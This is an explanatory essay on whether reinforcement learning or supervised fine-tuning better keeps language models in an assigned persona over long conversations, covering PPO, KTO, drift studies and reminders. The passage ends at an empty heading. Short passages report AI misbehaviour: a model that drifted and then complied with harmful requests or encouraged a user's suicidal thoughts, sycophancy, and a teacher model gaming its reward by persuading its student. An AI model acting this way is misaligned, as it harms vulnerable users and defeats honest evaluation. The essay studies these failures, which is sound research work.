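# Does reinforcement learning keep a language model's behaviour stable over long interactions better than supervised fine-tuning?

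## What would it mean for training to preserve behaviour, and how do the methods differ?

A developer can have a large language model play a character by describing one in the prompt. Researchers use such characters in place of real people, such as a student for a tutoring system to teach or a patient for a therapy system to talk to. A model prompted to play a clinically depressed patient might start with flat, hopeless replies, but after a little sympathy from the therapist, the patient can become cheerful and full of plans within a few turns. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe such patients as instantly "cured" in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model with three methods to try to keep it in character, and concluded that reinforcement learning succeeded where imitation tended to fail.

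### Drift and forgetting

A model's *persona* is the character, traits and situation that its prompt assigns to it. *Drift* is a growing departure from the persona, or from other instructions in the prompt, as the conversation gets longer. The cured patient is a case of drift. The model's parameters (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) are the same at the tenth turn as at the first, and only the text it is given has grown.

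*Forgetting* is a change in the model's parameters. For example, an engineer might train a chat model further on therapy dialogues and find that it has become worse at arithmetic, or that it now complies with requests it used to refuse. These changes are present from the first reply, so seeing them doesn't require a long conversation.

Forgetting and drift can occur independently. A model could lose every ability except playing patients and still keep one patient consistent for sixty turns, or it could keep all its old abilities, including playing a convincing depressed patient at turn one, and drift as badly as before. Lambert (2026) is describing forgetting when he remarks, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that reinforcement learning tends not to "squash" a model's general capabilities. His remark doesn't establish whether the patient would still be consistent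 at turn 40. Abdulhai and colleagues measured the two separately. They scored conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 lines for consistency with the persona, and they ran the trained model on AlpacaEval-2, a general test of instruction-following.

### The assigned persona and the default assistant

A chat model has a character even when the prompt assigns none. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) describe it as the "AI Assistant", a helpful, honest and harmless interlocutor that developers build up through several rounds of training after the model has learned to predict text. This *default assistant behaviour* is wrong for a model playing a depressed patient. Abdulhai and colleagues partly blame the cured patients on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for the kind of replies people prefer and, in their view, often leaves it overly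 cheerful. One use of reinforcement learning is therefore a suspected cause of the problem and another is the proposed remedy, which suggests that the effect depends a good deal on what the reward is for.

The two kinds of stability can conflict. Lu and colleagues also use the term "persona drift", but they mean a shift from the assistant persona into harmful or bizarre behaviour. A model that plays a gloomy character for ten turns and then returns to its warm default has recovered by their standard but failed by that of Abdulhai and colleagues. The right standard depends on the use. Someone simulating patients wants the model to stay gloomy. The operator of a public chatbot may not want the model to hold personas very firmly, since some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) work by giving it a different character to play.

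The conflict is much milder for some personas. Lu and colleagues found that models asked to be a lawyer or a debugger would typically take the role while still identifying themselves as an AI. Their scoring puts such replies in a middle category, "somewhat role-playing". A model can also lose its persona by copying the other speaker, a failure that has little to do with the assistant. In one sample conversation from Abdulhai and colleagues, the persona is Deborah, a community worker who has always lived in West Virginia. Her partner keeps praising the parks around Duluth, and Deborah soon repeats her partner's lines word for word, including the references to Duluth.

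Perfect steadiness is not always realistic either, because real patients sometimes get better. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that their approach treats identity as static and may penalise justified changes of tone.

### What all three methods adjust

A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Here $x$ stands for everything the model has read and $y$ for a reply. In the training data of Abdulhai and colleagues, $x$ contains the scenario, the persona and the conversation so far, and $y$ is the next line. The model with parameters $\theta$ gives the reply the probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The symbol $\pi$ stands for "policy", the usual term in reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses actions. All training changes $\theta$ so that some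 replies become more probable and others less.

The methods differ in where the replies come from and what the training signal contains. *On-policy* training uses text the current model has just produced, while *offline* training uses a fixed dataset, no matter who or what wrote it.

A single reply can be used to compare the methods. One of the sample personas in Abdulhai and colleagues' paper is Casey, a 19-year-old student with social anxiety who avoids giving opinions and apologises a lot. If a therapist asked about the weekend and Casey replied, "Honestly, I can't wait for the big party on Saturday," an LLM judge (a second language model that scores the text) would give the reply 0 for being inconsistent with the persona. A reply in character would get 1.

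### Supervised fine-tuning

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to reproduce given replies. Other names for it are imitation learning and behaviour cloning. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over examples from it, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the given reply, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the reply before that token. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.2, that token contributes $-\log 0.2$, or about 1.61, to the loss, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. Training therefore raises the probability of each token in the reply, always with the dataset's own text as the preceding context.

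If Casey's party line is in the dataset, SFT makes it more probable, because the formula doesn't use the judge's score of 0. Whoever runs the training can delete the line beforehand, and then the model learns nothing from it. If the dataset has a nervous reply in the same spot, the party line becomes less probable, but only because the probabilities must add up to one.

SFT also gives the model no practice at carrying on from its own mistakes, because Casey's earlier lines come from the dataset during training. In use, the model writes those lines itself, including any mistakes.

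### Proximal Policy Optimization

In *reinforcement learning* (RL) the model produces its own replies and training adjusts it according to a reward for them. *Proximal Policy Optimization* (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games, runs in a loop. The current model produces a batch of replies. A scorer assigns rewards. The algorithm takes several small training steps on that batch, discards it, and starts again with the updated model. In each round it maximises

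$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The state $s_t$ is what the model has read at step $t$, and the action $a_t$ is what it then produced. $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the batch. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the batch, so the ratio $\rho_t$ starts at 1 and rises or falls as training makes the action more or less probable. The *advantage* $A_t$ is how much better the action turned out than expected. The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit, and Schulman and colleagues suggest $\epsilon = 0.2$.

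Suppose the model itself produces the party line, and the reward is 0. A separate network, the *value function*, had predicted 0.7 from the conversation so far, so the advantage is $-0.7$. Lowering the line's probability improves the objective until the ratio reaches 0.8. Below that, the objective is flat at $0.8 \times (-0.7) = -0.56$, so PPO has no gradient to lower the probability further. If other updates in the same round had raised the ratio to 1.5, the minimum would be the unclipped value of $-1.05$, and PPO would still lower the probability. A nervous reply with a reward of 1 would have an advantage of $+0.3$, and PPO would raise its probability until the ratio reached 1.2. Schulman and colleagues added the clip because repeated steps on one batch could otherwise produce destructively large changes.

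(The numbers treat the whole line as one action, which is how Abdulhai and colleagues set up their problem. Most PPO code for language models computes the ratio token by token.)

PPO learns from the party line only when the model produces it, so once the line has become rare, the model trains almost entirely on its other outputs. In a practice conversation, each turn also builds on the model's own earlier turns, so a model that slips at turn 8 is scored on what it does at turn 9.

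The discount factor $\gamma$, a setting between 0 and 1, determines how much the reward for turn 9 also affects the credit given to turn 8. The advantage can include rewards from later steps, each multiplied by a power of $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ near 1, a passable reply that leads the conversation somewhere Casey can't plausibly follow would lose credit for the bad lines after it. With $\gamma = 0$, each line is credited only for its own reward. In standard RLHF, as Lambert explains, an episode is one prompt and one reply, so there are no later turns to count. Abdulhai and colleagues give a reward at every turn of a full dialogue, which is what "multi-turn" means in their title.

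### KL divergence and the two leashes

Most RL on language models adds a second restraint, which needs a measure of how far a model has moved. *KL divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

For example, after "I feel", the original model $Q$ might give "fine" a probability of 0.9 and "tired" 0.1, while the trained model $P$ gives each 0.5. The divergence is then $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1)$, about 0.51. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.37, so the order matters. With the trained model first, the average is over what the trained model would produce.

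In RLHF the trainer usually maximises reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before RL began, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to that copy.

The clip and this penalty do different jobs. The clip compares the model with its own version from the start of the round, and the comparison point moves forward every time. A token that becomes a fifth more probable in each round is about 38 times as probable after twenty rounds, without the clip ever objecting. The penalty compares the model with a fixed point and so limits the total distance. (Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, but theirs was another per-round restraint: they compared the new policy with the previous one, doubled $\beta$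 when a round moved too far and halved it when a round moved too little.)

Keeping a model close to its starting model during training ought to help against forgetting, but the effect on drift is less obvious. If the starting model loses its personas by turn ten, staying close to it would tend to preserve that fault.

### Kahneman-Tversky Optimization

*Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO) needs only a label on each reply, desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point. The loss is easiest to read as two cases, in the form that appears in *SLIME* (2026), a later paper on preference training:

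$$\ell(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

with

$$r_\theta = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad z_0 = \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\big)$$

Training minimises the average of $\ell$ over the dataset. The implied reward $r_\theta$ is positive when the model gives the reply a higher probability than the reference model does. It differs from the judge's reward $r$ in PPO. The reference point $z_0$ measures how far the model has moved from the reference model across possible replies $y'$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameter $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss flattens out, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are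 the weights on desirable and undesirable replies.

The party line is labelled "undesirable". With $\beta = 0.1$, a usual choice, $\lambda_U = 1$ and $z_0 = 0$, the loss is 0.5 before training, when the model equals its reference and $r_\theta$ is 0. The loss falls to 0.33 once the line is a thousand times less probable. So KTO pushes the line's probability down, as PPO does, but the line stays in the dataset and is used on every pass, whether or not the current model would ever produce it. The push fades out only when $r_\theta$ is very far from $z_0$, in either direction. Ethayarajh and colleagues see some merit in this fading, since an example that is extremely hard to fit may have the wrong label. They also warn that the method can end up ignoring hard examples that matter.

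To lower the loss on a good reply, the model has to favour that reply in particular, because the loss depends on the difference between $r_\theta$ and the reference point $z_0$. If a general shift raises $r_\theta$ for a nervous, in-character reply by 2 and also raises $z_0$ by 2, the difference is unchanged, and so is the loss.

Computing $z_0$ exactly would require the model to generate text, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with a reply to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and setting the average to zero if it is negative. The standard recipe therefore never has the model generate its own replies.

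The two weights compensate for imbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. With 800 good lines, 200 bad ones and $\lambda_D = 1$, $\lambda_U$ should be between about 2.7 and 4. They suggest that a ratio below 1 may work better for tasks where avoiding the bad outcome matters most, such as preventing toxic replies. Keeping a model from breaking character is arguably such a task.

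Abdulhai and colleagues made their KTO labels by rounding each line's consistency score to 0 or 1, so a line that scored 0.6 counts as much as one that scored 1.0. A numerical reward in PPO can preserve the difference between those scores.

### DPO, GRPO and the source of the data

Two other methods come up often in this literature. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their log-ratios to the reference model. It is normally offline. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a variant of PPO without the value function. It samples a group of replies to one prompt and computes each reply's advantage as its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

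A method's name does not determine where its data comes from. Ethayarajh and colleagues built a version of PPO that uses only a fixed dataset, with a reward of $+1$ for every preferred reply and $-1$ for every rejected one. Lambert notes that most nominally on-policy algorithms run slightly off-policy in practice, because the model changes between producing a batch and finishing training on it. Comparing "PPO" with "KTO" can therefore mean comparing loss functions, data sources, or both.

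### The claim and what would test it

Abdulhai and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "helps models maintain alignment with the initial persona over extended interactions", whereas "supervised or imitation-based methods" tend to drift. KTO doesn't fit neatly into this division. They also class it as an offline RL method, and it learns from outputs the judge rated poorly, which plain imitation can't do. If KTO counts as RL, the claim has to be narrowed to say that *online* RL prevents drift. The training order complicates the comparison further, because they ran SFT before applying PPO or KTO, so their PPO results reflect both SFT and PPO.

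Their main measure is *prompt-to-line consistency*, the share of a model's lines in a conversation that the judge finds consistent with the persona prompt. The claim is about whether this score stays steady over a conversation, more than how high it is on average. A model that scores 0.6 at both turn 5 and turn 60 follows its persona poorly but does not drift, while one that falls from 1.0 to 0.8 is drifting even though it scores higher throughout. It would support the claim if the RL model's score stayed flat while the other models' scores fell, with all of them trained from the same starting model on the same conversations. The evidence would be more convincing if the test personas were absent from training and the scores came from people or from a judge other than the one that supplied the reward.

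The claim would be in doubt if models trained by SFT held their personas over long conversations, or if RL models lost theirs. It would be much narrower if SFT caught up once someone removed the out-of-character lines from its dataset, because the advantage would then come from the judge's scores, and RL would be only one way of using them. The judge scores each line in isolation, so a model could also get a perfect 1.0 without really playing Casey, by giving the same anxious apology sixty times in a row. Evidence that RL causes less forgetting would be relevant to the claim only if someone also showed that models that change less in training drift less in conversation.

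## How much do current models drift in long conversations?

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before the conversation starts). One copy might be told "Always reply in French" while the other, playing the user, is told to be very happy. Later work on drift regularly cites this experiment, though the models it tested, LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, are now long out of date.

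The conversations ran for eight rounds, with one message from each copy per round. To test the French speaker at round 5, Li and colleagues took the conversation up to that point and replaced the user's fifth message with a probe question, such as what the model would do as a tourist in London. The probe never entered the real conversation, so it couldn't influence later rounds. Short programs scored the answers from 0 to 1. For the French prompt, the score was a language detector's probability that the answer was in French. The benchmark has 100 system prompts covering languages, answer formats, multiple-choice replies, memorised facts and characters, so only some are personas. Its advantage is that it doesn't use an LLM judge.

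Across 200 conversations with randomly paired prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less over successive rounds. GPT-3.5 drifted less, but its stability still fell by 10%. Li and colleagues also tested LLaMA2-chat with the probe for its partner's prompt and found that it gradually adopted the partner's instructions. In the example above, the replies would become less French and more joyful. This looks more like Deborah repeating her partner's lines about Duluth than a return to default assistant behaviour, which would not explain the added joy.

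### Attention decay

When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called *attention*, that determines how much that token contributes. Each of the model's attention heads computes its own set of weights, which add up to 1. In a longer conversation, the same total is spread over more text, which can leave less for the system prompt. Li and colleagues proposed that this *attention decay* contributes to drift.

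In the attention head they plotted, the prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If a head spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt's share would instead fall smoothly, from 10% after 1,000 tokens to 5% after 2,000, no matter who wrote the text. Their explanation is that the model's own words stay within the narrow region of its internal representations where the prompt started it off, while the other speaker's words widen that region. They proved the part about the model's own words for a transformer with some standard components removed.

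The evidence that attention decay causes drift is thin. The plot shows one head of LLaMA2-7B over 12 conversations, while the drift results come from the 70B chat model and GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues call the link between decay and drift a co-occurrence. But they also tested an intervention, *split-softmax*, which raises the prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. LLaMA2-chat-70B then followed its prompts better but lost some accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

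So attention to the prompt affects how well the model follows it. But that doesn't establish that falling attention caused the decline, because extra attention could help just as much in round 1. Split-softmax did best early in the conversation, and repeating the system prompt before the user's messages did better in the later rounds.

Li and colleagues also asked whether RLHF reduces drift. They compared LLaMA2-7B with its chat version, which Meta trained further with human feedback, and found that the chat version gave a larger share of its attention to the system prompt. They concluded that RLHF reduces drift without eliminating it. This goes too far, because they compared the two models' attention but not their drift. They also had no version with supervised fine-tuning alone, so they couldn't tell which part of the chat training made the difference.

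### Topic matters as well as length

More recent work suggests that drift does not build up steadily with every turn. Lu and colleagues studied how three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) move away from their default assistant behaviour. They averaged each model's internal activations while it played many different characters, and again while it behaved normally. The difference between the two averages is a direction called the "Assistant Axis". A reply's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its default.

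A stronger model then played the user in 100 conversations per topic area, each up to 15 turns long. The models under test had no system prompt. They drifted only slightly in coding and writing conversations, staying within their usual assistant range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved far towards the other end. This happened with all three tested models and with each simulated user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5).

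Lu and colleagues then tested how well the user's latest message predicted the model's next position on the axis. Its content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept models close to the assistant. Emotional disclosures, and demands that the model describe its inner experience, pushed them away. A model at turn 12 of a therapy conversation may therefore be far from its default mostly because of what the user just wrote. Conversation length still matters indirectly, since people tend to write different things at turn 12 than at turn 1.

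This movement can lead to harmful replies. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B one of 275 roles in the first turn of each conversation and a harmful request in the second. The model complied more often when its first reply was further from the assistant end. In one longer conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts.

These results don't transfer directly to simulated patients. In Lu and colleagues' therapy conversations, the model is the helper and drifts away from its assistant persona. Abdulhai and colleagues had the model play the patient, and their "cured" patients drifted towards sounding like a cheerful assistant.

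### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short compared with the coding sessions people now run. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 57 real sessions from users of two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI. It tested 23 models from ten organisations on one of the Claude Code sessions, which had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 messages in all.

They cut the transcript at 12 points. At each one they gave a model the preceding text and asked it to set the coding aside and answer a personal question, such as what its favourite programming language was. An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers from 0, for simply naming Python, to 3, for disclaiming preferences. The tested model also answered after meaningless filler text of the same length and turn structure. The *gap* is the score after filler minus the score after the real session, so a positive gap means the session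 moved the model away from its default assistant behaviour.

On the five questions about coding, the median gap was 0.43 on the scale from 0 to 3, and 17 of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at all 12 points, gaps ranged from −0.15 for Command R7B to 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Nemotron Super 120B. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but it scored below 1 in both conditions and talked freely about its preferences even after filler text.

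The newest models vary just as much. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest of any model, while Claude Fable 5.1 had a gap of 0.16 and GPT-6 Astra had a gap of 0.01.

Most of the shift came early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after the first message, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a gap of 0.04 after five messages and 0.68 after 25. In a larger run on all 57 sessions, the gap was slightly smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. The main measurements gave models a fixed-size window of text, which could hide an effect of length, but Ding and colleagues repeated them with untruncated transcripts and found an overall change of 0.01 from start to end. Compaction, in which the coding tool replaces earlier conversation with a summary, also made little difference. These models mostly shifted once and stayed there, so they didn't drift in the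 sense of a gap that keeps growing.

The absolute size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. Across the 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 answering, the average gap was about 0.17 according to the main judge, but averages from five judges from different model families ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. Their scores did agree on which models shifted more than others.

The transcript also presented Claude's side of the conversation to the 23 models as their own. A model could therefore have picked up Claude's style from the transcript without any tendency to drift that way in its own sessions. Ding and colleagues acknowledge they haven't tested this for the full set of models.

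No one had told the models to have no preferences. A second test measures instruction-following more closely. Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction or formatting, and scored the output without an LLM judge. Four Claude models broke this rule more often after the real session than after filler. Most models from other organisations followed it, though several wrote far more than they did after filler.

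By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that coding kept models close to the assistant. Both groups tested Qwen 3 32B, for which Ding and colleagues found a positive gap in all 57 sessions, but their methods differed. Lu and colleagues measured activations during the coding conversation, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with personal questions. The two measures can also give different results within one model. When Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the assistant end, its answers did not become more assistant-like.

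(Long conversations can also make models worse at the task itself. Ding and colleagues cite *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, by Philippe Laban and colleagues, which reports a loss of correctness when users leave a task underspecified. A model could fail in this way with its persona intact.)

### Where two models end up when they talk to each other

Simulations often have a model on both sides of the conversation, so some of the apparent drift may come from the partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. When both debaters were copies of the same model, the conversations ended in a style characteristic of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call these end states "attractors" and identified them by converting each reply to a list of 384 numbers that represent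 its meaning, then comparing the final replies.

Their main score for how distinct a model's end region is, $S_{\text{basin}}$, runs from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take anything above 1 as a sign of separation, but the formula makes this threshold meaningless. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the spreads of two models' final replies and $d$ is the distance between their centres, the score for model A against its nearest neighbour B works out as

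$$S_{\text{basin}}(A) = 1 + \frac{W_B + d^2}{W_A}$$

This is above 1 for any data with some spread. Two models with equal spreads and the same centre would score 2, and four of the eight models in their results score below that. Their repeat runs are better evidence. Conversations started with different random seeds ended in similar regions, and so did conversations in which the models discussed the topic without taking sides.

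When two different models debated, each tended to move towards the other's usual region, but not equally. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly, and GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to pull. Li and colleagues saw something similar when LLaMA2-chat took up its partner's instructions. Whether a persona holds might therefore depend on the partner. Ko and Geiping also recount a more extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which over 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to exchanges of symbols.

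### What reminders can fix

If models drift because the prompt is far back in the conversation, repeating it should help. Ding and colleagues tried several insertions with Claude Sonnet 5 on ten sessions and repeated their coding questions afterwards:

| Text inserted | Mean score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An unrelated exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| An unrelated exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
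| An unrelated exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| One reminder of the assistant's identity, with a formatting example | 2.91 |
| The reminder stated twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The reminders worked almost perfectly, but they included the sentence "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which nearly gives away the answer to a question about a favourite language. The unrelated exchanges are more informative because they contained nothing about the model's identity and still recovered a good part of the loss, so almost any short, disciplined exchange partly reverses the drift. A reminder of the user's original goal for the session did worse, and its effect faded as the session continued.

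*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reminders help models keep an assigned persona. It used models much closer to the current frontier: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. The 1,200 conversations had 28 turns each. Every four turns, four LLM judges rated the student's symptoms on a clinical questionnaire without seeing the persona prompt.

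Reinserting the whole persona prompt reduced the modelled rate of drift by 35–38% compared with no intervention. A two-sentence instruction to remember the persona reduced it by 22–27%, and no intervention eliminated drift. Leins and colleagues left out low-intensity ADHD personas, which earlier work had found barely drift, so these figures are for personas that were already likely to drift.

The software removed each reminder after a single reply, so on the fixed schedule the student had a fresh copy of the persona in its context for only three of its 14 replies. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a permanently repeated prompt would do, and a reduction of about a third isn't strong evidence against the idea that distance from the prompt is the problem.

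The most successful method reduced drift by 87% by having another model write specific corrections, such as an instruction to seem more distracted. The model writing the corrections saw the judges' ratings for each symptom, and the same ratings determined the final result. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect a better fit to the questionnaire rather than a more convincing student. The same problem arises whenever a judge both guides and grades a model, including when the judge supplies a reward for PPO.

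Leins and colleagues also cite earlier studies by members of their group, which found that models can keep answering in character when asked directly about their persona, even as the persona fades from their ordinary conversation. A test based on probe questions could miss this drift. Prompt-to-line consistency, the main measure used by Abdulhai and colleagues, is more likely to catch it because the judge scores the lines of the conversation itself.

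Drift also depends on how software presents the conversation to the model. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, suspected that models in simulated dialogues lose track of which lines are their own. They stored each conversation with neutral speaker names and relabelled every line as "self" or "partner" before a model read it, without changing the words or their order. In conversations of up to 20 lines, this reduced drift for all three models they tried, and human checkers found that it eliminated echoing, in which one speaker starts to mirror the other. For GPT-4o-mini, drift in the persona's stated emotions fell by 0.75 standard deviations. The method required no training, so a comparison between training methods is only fair if every model gets its conversation history in the same format.

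### What this says about reinforcement learning

LLaMA2-chat is the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent drift, since it was trained with RLHF and still drifted from its instructions within eight rounds. But it is a weak test of what Abdulhai and colleagues propose, because RLHF usually trains on single replies. Li and colleagues blame drift on the mismatch between this training and open-ended conversation. Leins and colleagues suggest that sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whoever the model is talking to, also contributes, so a reward for pleasing the user could make drift worse.

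The results for newer models are harder to interpret because commercial developers combine several kinds of training. Ding and colleagues sort their 23 models into reasoning models, which usually get extra reinforcement learning on problems such as mathematics and code, and non-reasoning models. Averaging their figures gives a gap of 0.51 for the 12 reasoning models and 0.35 for the 11 others. If more reinforcement learning of any kind made models steadier, one would expect the opposite. I would not read much into this, because the models differ in size, data and maker, and the gaps for the four Claude models in the reasoning group alone range from −0.05 to 0.83. The categories also don't reliably show how a model was trained, since LLaMA2-chat would count as non-reasoning despite its RLHF.

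None of these studies compares two versions of one model that differ only in whether they had reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the score of a model trained with both falls from 0.9 to 0.7 over a conversation. Reinforcement learning halved the drop if the score would have fallen to 0.5 with supervised fine-tuning alone, but it caused the drop if the score would have stayed at 0.9. We can't distinguish these cases by measuring only the finished model.

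## What happened when PPO, supervised fine-tuning and KTO were compared directly?

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, to play people in conversation. They compared four versions: the original model, a model trained by SFT, and two that continued from SFT with either KTO or PPO. Each version talked to a partner that stayed the same throughout, and a larger language model judged whether its lines fitted its persona.

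This experiment trained the simulated patient or student and kept the therapist or teacher fixed, because the goal was a more dependable simulated person for training and testing assistants. Most reinforcement learning on dialogue instead trains the assistant and keeps the simulated user fixed.

### The three roles

In *open-ended conversation*, two characters with long biographies chat and look for something in common. The biographies are a random sample of 100 from an earlier study.

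In *education*, the model plays a student with one of 27 learning styles. One elementary-school student, for example, learns best from short stories and should keep asking for them whatever the teacher does. Earlier work had found that a simulated student could easily be persuaded to adopt a style that was easier to teach, so a teacher model could earn reward by persuading the student instead of teaching well.

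In *mental health*, the model plays one of 100 patients that GPT-4o-mini wrote from clinical sources. The role is hard to stay in because the therapist is instructed to push gently past surface-level answers and to ask about anything that contradicts an earlier statement. One patient, Henry, is a construction manager who hides his frustration behind humour and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. He first dismisses "therapy-nonsense", but by his fifth line he admits he is afraid of being exposed as less put together than he pretends. The judge marked that line as out of character, though a real person like Henry might well open up after gentle, persistent questioning.

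Larger models did no better than the untrained 8B model at playing the patient. In a small sample of conversations, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.639 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.459, compared with 0.657 for the 8B model. Both larger models scored at least 0.94 in the other two roles.

To create training data, the researchers had three small models (Llama 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B) hold conversations of 10, 20, 40 and 60 lines, counting both speakers. The prompts included reminders to stay in role, and the software regenerated replies that were out of role. The researchers report about 39,000 lines, from roughly 800 conversations per role according to the main text or 1,200 according to the appendix. The 39,000 lines are probably the total for each role, since 1,200 conversations averaging 32.5 lines make exactly that number.

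### Three measures of consistency

The judge is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. For prompt-to-line consistency, it gives a one-sentence explanation and a verdict on each line, and the conversation's score is the average of the verdicts:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Here $P$ is the persona prompt, $r_t$ is the simulated person's $t$-th line, $T$ is the number of such lines, and $J$ is 1 for a consistent line and 0 for an inconsistent one. In a 10-line conversation the simulated person has five lines, so each inconsistent line lowers the score by 0.2.

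*Line-to-line consistency* measures whether the simulated person contradicts earlier lines of their own:

$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Because the score is a minimum, a line scores 0 if it conflicts with even one earlier line. In practice, the judge reads the whole history at once and lists the conflicting lines. It isn't given the persona, so a character who contradicts the persona in the same way throughout can score 1. The researchers also ran conversations of up to 300 lines before training. Llama's and Mistral's line-to-line scores rose while their prompt-to-line scores gradually fell, and the researchers suggest that the lines that were inconsistent with the prompt were still consistent with each other.

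For *Q&A consistency*, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions about the persona, and the model answers them at each point in the conversation:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{I}\big[J(a_k, \hat{a}_{t,k}) = 1\big]$$

Here $K$ is the number of questions, $a_k$ is the correct answer to question $k$, $\hat{a}_{t,k}$ is the model's answer after turn $t$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the judge labels the two as matching. The model has its persona in its context when it answers, so this measure, like others based on probe questions, can miss drift in its ordinary dialogue.

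The researchers used only prompt-to-line consistency as the training reward. It took less compute than the other two, and they considered it the closest to human judgement.

### What the judge gets wrong

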